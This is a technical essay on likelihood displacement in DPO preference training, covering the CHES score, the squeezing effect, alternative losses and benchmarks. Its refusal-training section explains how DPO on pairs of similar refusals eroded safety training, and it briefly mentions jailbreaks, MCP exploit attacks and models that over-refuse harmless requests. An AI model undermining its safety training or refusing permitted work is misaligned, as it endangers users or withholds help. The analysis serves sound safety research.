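For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. In the gradient inner product, each pair of positions contributes the inner product of its two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

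$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is the gradient condition with hidden embeddings in place of gradients and the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing it requires only one forward pass through the model and no training.

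To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a model on each subset separately and measured the change in the average log-probability of its chosen responses. In all three models, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs sharply lowered the probability of the chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

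Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did much worse. Pal and colleagues had linked small edit distances to displacement in 2024. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the same data by edit distance (adjusted for length), the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset and only slightly less likely in the rest. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings was no better. Two responses can therefore share most of their words without causing displacement, and wording alone is a poor guide to how similarly a model represents them.

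However, CHES also depends on response length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If they all equalled 1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score $100 \times 150 - 100^2 = 5{,}000$, and swapping the two would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. Neither of the other measures captures this difference, so some of CHES's advantage may come from length rather than similar content. That would still fit the gradient condition, since a longer response sums more token gradients and so tends to have a larger overall gradient. To filter data, the researchers used a length-adjusted version of CHES.

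### The squeezing effect

CHES compares the two responses in a pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, started instead from the observation that every response they tracked in their DPO runs became less likely, including paraphrases that had never appeared in training. Since probabilities must sum to one, they asked where the lost probability had gone.

When training only pushes a token down, the softmax gradient lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gets the largest boost. The first column of the table gives the starting probabilities of four tokens, and each remaining column shows the effect of one step of the same size on the scores.

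| Token | Before | Push down the fourth | Push down the first | Push up the second, push down the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

Pushing down the fourth token frees less than 0.01 of probability, but the first token gains 0.17. The rest of that gain comes from the second and third tokens, which training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in logistic regression, a simple classifier with a softmax output, the most likely remaining option always gains. The effect is generally stronger when the model was already confident and when the rejected option was already unlikely. If training pushes down the first token instead, every alternative gains.

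This is one reason the source of the responses might matter. Off-policy responses are often unlikely under the trained model, and pushing their probability down further shifts probability towards the outputs that are already most likely. On-policy responses are more likely under the model, so rejecting them should cause less unintended damage.

To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself, which training was still pushing up, and paraphrases of the rejected response lost it faster still. To find what was gaining probability, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability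 of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90.

The top tokens can change during training, and they do not necessarily form a sentence the model would write. The rise to −63 therefore shows that the model became more confident in its first choices, not that one particular response came to dominate. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

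*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same pattern in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, trained on Anthropic's dialogue pairs. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while that of the remaining responses fell by 24.76. This last drop is hard to explain by the similarity of the two responses alone, because responses outside the pair fell more than the chosen ones did. To address the problem, the paper weakens the gradient on rejected responses that are already unlikely.

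Other researchers have extended the explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. For models that process both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can remain large and noisy.

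### Can squeezing lower the chosen response?

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing does not fully explain displacement, because DPO also pushes the chosen response up. For one-word responses with a fixed hidden embedding, the two pushes together raise the chosen word's score, lower the rejected word's score by the same amount, and leave all other scores unchanged, so the chosen word can only become more likely. In the last column of the table, where the second token is the chosen response, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.65, and the first token, which squeezing would favour, drops to 0.31.

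The one-word experiments give a further reason to doubt the squeezing explanation. Before DPO, the chosen word usually had a probability of at least 0.85, so it was already the most likely word. Squeezing would have raised that probability further, but it fell.

The proof does not extend to longer responses. Once two responses differ, the model predicts the rest of each from different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different predictions and no longer cancel token by token. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect is more complicated than their simple case, and they consider Razin and colleagues' conclusions consistent with their own.

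An experiment on the SFT stage helps separate the two explanations. If squeezing is worst when rejected responses are unlikely, fine-tuning on both chosen and rejected responses before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this and found that the probability of other responses fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the ordinary DPO model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both had slightly favoured the ordinary model.

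But when *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated the recipe, the chosen responses fell by 12.20, compared with 11.90 without it. Unrelated responses, measured separately, fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55. The margin also grew by only 8.86 instead of 14.45, so the smaller fall in unrelated responses may partly reflect weaker training. On this evidence, squeezing explains why unrelated responses lose probability better than it explains why chosen ones do.

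### Could the fall be part of what the model should learn?

These explanations treat displacement as a side effect of how training changes the model. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that it can instead be part of the target. They describe an update by how much it changes the relative probability of each response, rescaled to sum to one:

$$q(y) \propto \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

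Won and colleagues call $q$ the differential information distribution and study its entropy, which is low when a few responses dominate and high when the distribution is spread out. They claim that learning low-entropy information concentrates probability on responses the model already finds likely, while learning high-entropy information smooths the model's distribution by moving probability from its most likely responses to a wider range. Chosen responses are often close to the most likely ones, so smoothing lowers their probability. They expect this in general instruction-following, where preferences mix many criteria such as style, helpfulness and safety.

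For Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy of the information in the preferences was between 464 and 696 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), depending on beta, compared with 375 nats for the reference model. The chosen responses became less likely during DPO, as the account predicts.

The entropy comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can become more concentrated and still have a high-entropy $q$. Suppose the probabilities of three responses change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.1, 0.05). The model is now more concentrated on the first response, but $q$ is about (0.55, 0.23, 0.23), which has an entropy of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the original model. The entropy estimates are also unstable. On a second dataset, Magpie-Pro, the estimate from the preferences was 882 nats at a beta of 0.2, but the estimate from a DPO model trained with the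 same beta was 426 nats. The two should agree if DPO has converged.

Smoothing cannot account for the one-word experiments either. A preference for No over Never contains no information about whether Yes should become more likely.

Won and colleagues did test directly whether preventing the fall helps. They trained Mistral 7B on Magpie-Pro and a related dataset, Magpie-G27, using a variant of DPO that raises the likelihood of chosen responses while lowering that of rejected ones or holding it steady. The variant did better than ordinary DPO on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but mostly worse on open-ended instructions. After training on Magpie-G27, it won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while ordinary DPO won between 25.4% and 30.0% depending on beta. After training on Magpie-Pro, it won 19.6%, within ordinary DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%.

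## Refusal training that made models refuse less

When Won and colleagues kept chosen responses from becoming less likely, their models improved on some tests and got worse on others. There is clearer evidence from safety training that a drop in likelihood does harm. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and both refused far fewer of them afterwards.

### Design and results

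Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many unsafe requests. They used about 370 prompts for training and about 65 for testing, all from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should decline. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. If both were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them, though choosing at random gave similar results.

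Because the models already refused most of these requests, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

After one pass through the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The test prompts showed similar drops. The researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain this result.

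For each model, the researchers chose the largest learning rate at which the loss ended lower than it began, so the loss fell even as the refusals disappeared. This is a reason for caution about *DOG-DPO* (2026), a method for selecting safety data. It treats a falling loss and a growing margin as signs that its selected pairs give a good training signal, but neither shows whether a model is refusing more.

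The learning rate was also 50 times that used in the one-word experiments. A lower rate might have caused a smaller drop, so the size of the drop is specific to this setup.

### How a pair of refusals can lead to compliance

In one pair that Razin and colleagues print, both of Gemma's refusals begin "I cannot provide". Call the shared opening $p$ and the two continuations $u_w$ and $u_l$. The probability of the opening appears in both responses, so it cancels:

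$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(u_w \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(u_l \mid x, p)$$

The same happens with the reference model's probabilities. If the trained model's chance of opening with these words falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 0.98 and the margin stays the same. The loss on this pair therefore has no direct effect on whether the model starts to refuse, the decision that matters most for safety.

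The loss permits this drop, but the cause is probably the same one that made "Yes" more likely when a model learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting one refusal from another cancels much of what they share, so moving away from the rejected one can make refusals in general less likely. On an unsafe prompt, most of the probability that refusals lose has to go to responses that comply.

If a pair instead contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, the two usually diverge within the first few words, so the loss directly rewards the model for favouring the refusal's opening.

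Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. The second result doesn't fit this account well. If probability simply moved away from whatever kind of response a pair contained, training on two non-refusals should have made the models refuse more. Part of the damage may therefore be a more general weakening of earlier safety training, which Razin and colleagues note other researchers had already seen after ordinary SFT on seemingly harmless data.

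### Three remedies

The researchers tried three ways to prevent the drop:

- They added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for raising the likelihood of the chosen response.
- They replaced the sampled responses with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled ones, which came from a range of models, and paired one refusal with one non-refusal for every prompt.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses the model represented least similarly.

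The table gives the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses, along with the effect on refusals.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

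Filtering worked better than the SFT term, even though the researchers had tuned that term's strength for the highest refusal rate. They did not rank the human-labelled pairs against the other two remedies, and a ranking would be hard to interpret because those runs used a learning rate one-fifth as large. IPO, a related loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, showed a similar pattern.

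The last row is the most informative. With filtering, the chosen responses still lost much of the likelihood they lost in ordinary DPO, yet the models refused more. With the SFT term, the chosen responses became more likely, but refusals improved less. A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to whether training has done harm.

The two remedies that changed the data also both favoured pairs that contrasted refusal with compliance. Every human-labelled pair did this, and the filter favoured such pairs because those in which both responses refused or both complied tended to have higher CHES scores. The judge's labels already identify these contrasts, so a developer could discard the other pairs without computing CHES. None of the four training runs in the table tests this simpler filter.

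None of the experiments used a random 5% of the pairs for comparison. Five percent is only about 18 pairs, which fit into one batch, while the full dataset needs about 12 batches, so some of the benefit could come from training less. But that can't be the whole explanation, because less training would only bring the refusal rate back towards its starting point, and the rate rose above it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when more were kept, refusals dropped again.

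### When displacement is benign and when it is catastrophic

Whether displacement is benign or catastrophic depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen one loses. It was benign in the filtered runs, where the chosen responses became less likely but the models refused more often, so other refusals must have gained probability. In the unfiltered runs, compliant answers gained it instead.

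Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many models there. This evidence is indirect, since researchers can rarely sort all the responses that gain probability into good and bad. Razin and colleagues chose to study refusals because they are easier to classify. Their inference about general instruction tuning is still plausible, because a request for a cover letter, for example, has many good answers, and probability lost by one can easily go to another.

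Mathematics is different because few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

The refusal training failed even though there are many acceptable ways to refuse a request, just as there are many good cover letters. Unlike the quality of a cover letter, safety depended on one choice, whether to comply, and in most pairs both responses made the same choice. Harm is therefore most likely when the two responses agree on the property that matters and the model already gives the opposite behaviour a substantial probability.

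In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that when a DPO step makes the chosen response less likely, probability moves mainly to the model's most likely response. This rule resembles the squeezing effect but is more general. To study where probability goes, they sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model, then trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely response. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted response. If that response is wrong, DPO can reinforce a mistake that appears in none of the pairs.

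The rule does not explain the lost refusals. Both models refused at least about three-quarters of the requests, so the most likely response to most prompts was probably a refusal, and the rule would predict more refusals.

### Later safety training

In later studies, DPO has usually made models refuse more. Two of them tested similar models on attacks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. These attacks make harmful requests look harmless. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that DPO raised the refusal rate of Gemma-2-2B-IT from 32% to 45% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35% to 43%. *MCP Safety Training* (2025), which used 4,410 pairs, also reports limited gains. By its strictest measure, the best model still failed to refuse two-thirds of the attacks.

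These models are close in size and family to the ones Razin and colleagues used, so model size can't explain the opposite result. The difference may come from how often the models refused before training. They refused at most 35% of the attacks, so two responses sampled from them would rarely both have been refusals.

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) took base models from eight families, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models general instruction tuning, then trained them with DPO on a public safety dataset. The models became much harder to attack, even though the likelihood of chosen responses fell markedly in the run they plotted. However, the models also gave lower-quality answers and refused more harmless requests. The researchers' own loss, which holds both responses closer to their original likelihoods, avoided these problems. It also weights the pairs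 differently from DPO, so the comparison does not show that displacement caused them.

DPO can also reduce refusals without refusal training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), training on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, lowered refusal rates by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points in two versions of a model. Human raters may prefer helpful answers, so a drop in refusals does not by itself show displacement.

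Some developers now filter safety data for pairs whose responses differ clearly in safety. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum difference in risk score between the two responses and discards pairs whose chosen response is unsafe. The recipe in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) pairs the best and worst of several sampled responses and keeps the pair only if their safety scores differ by at least 1 on a five-point scale. That rule excludes ties, but it would still keep a pair of refusals scored 5 and 4.

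*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs worked better for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger original dataset. This fits Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly distinct pairs, although filtering can also help by removing wrong labels.

Preference training can also go wrong when the chosen and rejected responses are too easy to tell apart. *More is Less* (2025) found that models were safest when they had generated both sets of responses themselves. Training on responses from stronger models made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. According to the paper, a simple classifier could easily separate chosen from rejected responses when the data included those from stronger models, so a model could learn superficial cues instead of what makes a response safe.

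The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar experience with a small language model. When its developers used human-written refusals as the chosen responses, the model refused too often and lost other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, following a system prompt to refuse, did not have these effects.

The self-generated pairs in the refusal experiment failed because in most of them both responses refused or both complied, not because the model had written them. The later results support using pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies, but the style is otherwise similar. They also expose a gap in how Razin and colleagues compared remedies. The comparison measured only refusals of unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

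Even a pair with the right contrast has a limited effect, because its gradient nearly vanishes once the margin is wide. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to keep raising the likelihood of the safe response.

None of these later studies repeats the refusal experiment on a larger model. Razin and colleagues tested only two sizes and do not claim that the failure is universal. The refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 26 in the 2-billion-parameter one, but the models also differ in family and earlier training, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

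Larger models may face the same problem for a different reason. If a model refuses 95% of unsafe requests, at least 90% of the pairs sampled from it will contain two refusals. The more often a model already refuses unsafe requests, the fewer useful contrasts this recipe produces, unless developers filter the pairs or elicit compliant answers to use as the rejected responses.

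## Changing the loss to keep chosen responses likely

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term to the loss stopped chosen responses from losing likelihood, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Researchers have since proposed many other losses that keep chosen responses likely. If absolute likelihood drives performance, these losses should produce better models. This is an imperfect test because each new loss also changes the margin, the distance from the reference model or the effective amount of training.

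### What a likelier chosen response costs

The simplest change is to add an SFT term, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues did in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024):

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term, which many papers call a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with such a term.

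Adding an SFT term on the chosen response can turn a step that lowers its log-probability into one that raises it. For the earlier pair, the squared gradient lengths were 4 (chosen) and 9 (rejected) and the inner product was 5, so a plain DPO step lowered the chosen log-probability by 1 and widened the margin by 3. An SFT term with half the weight of the DPO gradient changes the direction of the step from $\nabla_w - \nabla_l$ to $1.5\,\nabla_w - \nabla_l$. The chosen log-probability then rises by $1.5 \times 4 - 5 = 1$, the rejected one falls by 1.5, and the margin grows by 2.5.

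More generally, an SFT term of relative weight $w$ adds $w\,(\|\nabla_w\|^2 - \langle \nabla_w, \nabla_l \rangle)$ to the growth of the margin. This quantity is negative exactly when plain DPO would lower the likelihood of the chosen response. The term therefore slows the margin's growth on the pairs where it is needed, and on all other pairs it increases both the chosen likelihood and the margin.

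DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead weakens the rejected term by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - f\,g_l)\big)$$

The table shows both methods on the same pair.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

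With $f$ at two-thirds, DPO-Shift moves the parameters in exactly the same direction as the SFT term in the table, but only two-thirds as far. These shorter steps are the only reason it seems to give up more margin for the likelihood it restores. The two methods diverge later in training, because the SFT term keeps its strength as the margin grows while the whole DPO-Shift gradient shrinks.

Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for one step. Compared with a DPO step from the same parameters, a DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $(1-f)\langle \nabla_w, \nabla_l \rangle$ and a smoothed version of reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) in proportion to $(1-f)\big(\langle \nabla_w, \nabla_l \rangle - \|\nabla_l\|^2\big)$. They measured both quantities on UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3 8B after SFT. The first was positive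 for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so weakening the rejected term usually makes the chosen response more likely but reduces the margin.

In their trained models too, a smaller $f$ made the chosen responses more likely and lowered reward accuracy. But at $f = 0.99$, the chosen responses were already visibly more likely than after DPO, while reward accuracy had hardly changed.

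Over a whole training run, the trade-off can disappear. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* compared several losses on its small Pythia model, DPO-Shift lowered the likelihood of chosen responses slightly less than DPO did (by 10.60 instead of 11.90) and still ended with a slightly larger margin (14.81 instead of 14.45). *ACPO* (2026), which scales down the rejected term in models that process images and text, also reports a higher likelihood for chosen responses with no loss of margin. This is probably because a weaker rejected term makes the quantity inside the sigmoid grow more slowly, so the gradient takes longer to vanish and the true margin has more time to widen.

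### Which losses separate policies A and B

Policies A and B, from the first example of the DPO loss, both have a margin of 10. Policy A raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5, while policy B lowered it by 20. Comparing their losses under each method shows how strongly the method penalises lowering the log-probability of both responses.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) write it in *Rethinking DPO*, the loss is

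$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_w - g_l - \lambda \max(0, -g_w)\,]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As long as the chosen response stays at or above its reference likelihood, the loss is ordinary DPO. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still reduce the loss without limit by pushing the rejected response down. In their small simulation with four prompts, DPO-Positive stopped chosen responses from falling but did little to raise them.

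Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the trained model's probability for that response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_w - \log(\kappa\, e^{g_l} + 1 - \kappa)\,]\big)$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.5, driving the rejected response to zero probability adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the term in square brackets. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. The bracket starts at zero, so if the loss never rises, the bracket never becomes negative and $g_w$ never falls below $\log(1-\kappa)$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, this floor means the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a single pair whose loss falls at every step. On a full dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the floor does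 not hold for every pair.

Standard DPO computes its regulariser only on labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues addressed the missing part with proximalized preference optimisation (PRO). Comparing every possible response is computationally infeasible, so PRO groups all the unlabelled responses to a prompt into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the version for preference pairs, the loss includes comparisons between each labelled response and the hyper response, and treats these comparisons as ties.

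A tie penalises any difference between two log-ratios. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the group of all other responses holds almost all the probability under both the trained and the reference model. Its log-ratio is therefore close to zero, and each tie pulls a labelled response back towards its reference likelihood. The penalty is much larger for policy B, which moved the two responses by 20 and 30, than for policy A, which moved each by 5.

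Gradient gating weakens the rejected term only when the rejected response is already very unlikely:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - G\,g_l)\big), \qquad G = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and training treats $G$ as a constant when computing the gradient. The gate $G$ is close to 1 when $s$ is well above 0.1 and falls to about 0.007 as $s$ approaches zero. A second version of the gate uses the probabilities of the response's least likely tokens instead of this mean.

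The next table gives the losses for 100-token responses with beta at 0.1. It omits PRO, whose loss also depends on the weight given to ties.

| Loss | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.693 | 1.263 | 1.513 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.693 | 0.320 | 0.356 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
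| Bounded-DPO, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.449 | 2.066 |
| Gradient gating | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Under DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO, policy B has a higher loss than the untrained reference model. With the SFT term or DPO-Shift, B's loss is higher than A's but still lower than the reference model's. Gradient gating does not distinguish A from B, because the rejected response's typical token probability under B is still about 0.27, and the gate starts to close only when that probability nears 0.1 (a log-probability of about −230 for a 100-token response). Gating addresses the squeezing effect, which is strongest for unlikely rejected responses, rather than the fall in likelihood of both responses.

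The DPO-Shift formula also shows why $f$ should not exceed 1. If it does, lowering the log-likelihoods of both responses by the same amount improves the loss, and the model can do this indefinitely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with $f = 1.05$, it soon produced unreadable text.

### Tasks with few correct answers

The best early evidence that restoring likelihood helps came from reasoning problems. Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write many solutions to each training problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They tested the trained models on GSM8K (school-level word problems), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one round of training.

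| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The SFT term helped on all three tests, and doing SFT first was no substitute for it. Three more rounds, each with new pairs from the latest model, raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%.

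On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the SFT term, which fits the idea that the loss of likelihood was limiting DPO's performance. The results on ARC-Challenge and MATH fit less well. The chosen solutions became slightly more likely on both, even under plain DPO, yet accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and not at all on MATH. A fall in average likelihood therefore can't explain why DPO failed on MATH.

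The SFT term also provides extra training on correct solutions. On MATH, SFT alone gained 4.3 of the 5.2 points that the combined loss gained, without using rejected solutions. But on GSM8K, neither SFT nor DPO alone came close to the combined loss. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT alone falls short because it also makes wrong solutions more likely. This can happen as in the worked example, where a step along $\nabla_w$ alone raises the chosen response by 4 and the rejected one by 5.

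A later mathematics experiment did not reproduce the benefit of adding an SFT term. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model, on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning pairs. On GSM8K, the model scored 27.45% with DPO and 26.91% with DPO plus an SFT term. It scored 29.04% with DPO-Positive and 29.95% with Bounded-DPO.

One possible reason is the strength of the SFT term. Cho and colleagues warn that with common settings ($\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$), it pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This holds if the term sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, as in their formula, but Pang and colleagues divide the sum by length. For a 100-token response, the summed term starts with a weight of 20 relative to DPO, while the divided term starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.5 when the margin is about 14. In the worked example, any weight above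 3 makes the margin shrink, so two losses both called "DPO with an SFT term" can have opposite effects on the margin.

The source of the pairs may also matter. Pang and colleagues sampled most of their solutions from the model they were training, so both responses in a pair started out reasonably likely. They say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary for responses from other models, or how well their method would work on instructions without a clear best answer.

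### Open-ended requests

Shi and colleagues studied requests of that kind. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a private preference dataset. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which has no further effect once the chosen response is ahead by a set amount. They used a reward model to score the trained models' answers to 433 prompts against those of other systems, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and converted the difference in score into a probability of winning.

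The win probability was highest when the likelihood of held-out chosen responses was in the middle of its range, so likelier chosen responses did not always mean a better model. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the results better than a straight line, with a typical error about a quarter smaller for both model sizes. The best models also did not combine the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps between the two likelihoods went together with declining performance after about 1,000 training steps.

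The curve has the same shape as the one from summarisation training. Length is unlikely to explain it, since a model's average answer length had little relation to the likelihood of chosen responses. But the models differed in many other ways, so the curve by itself does not show that likelihood caused the changes in quality.

The researchers came closer to a causal test by adding an SFT term to DPO at four strengths, with three values of beta. Performance barely changed when the term had little effect on the likelihood of chosen responses, and could end up below its best level when the term raised that likelihood. The SFT term can therefore be used to control likelihood, but strengthening it does not always improve performance.

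Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a modest fall in the likelihood of chosen responses to more varied output. Models that gave these responses a lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, and early in training their win probability rose as variety increased. But on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, models answered better when they gave chosen responses a higher likelihood. A factual question has one right answer, so varied output mostly means more mistakes. Won and colleagues found a similar split.

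The likelihood of chosen responses can still fall too far. Shi and colleagues found two warning signs in the model's ten most likely next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, the probabilities of these tokens first became more even, as tokens from the chosen responses lost some of their lead. Later they became less even, which the researchers take to mean that other tokens had overtaken those from the chosen responses. This turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, the total probability of the ten tokens fell, so the model was more likely to pick a nearly random token. A developer could stop training when either sign appears, without aiming for any particular likelihood.

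### How much the new losses gain over DPO

Most of the other tests used general benchmarks, including MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to open-ended instructions with those of a baseline model, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as to use a required format.

| Loss | Model | Benchmark | DPO | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
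| DPO-Shift, best setting | Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.74 |
| DPO-Shift, best setting | Qwen 2 7B | MT-Bench | 6.88 | 7.04 |
| DPO with an SFT term | Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval | 25.25 | 25.95 |
| DPO with an SFT term | Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.73 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval | 25.25 | 26.46 |
| DPO-Positive | Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.73 | 72.46 |
| Bounded-DPO | Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval | 25.25 | 27.15 |
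| Bounded-DPO | Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.73 | 74.28 |
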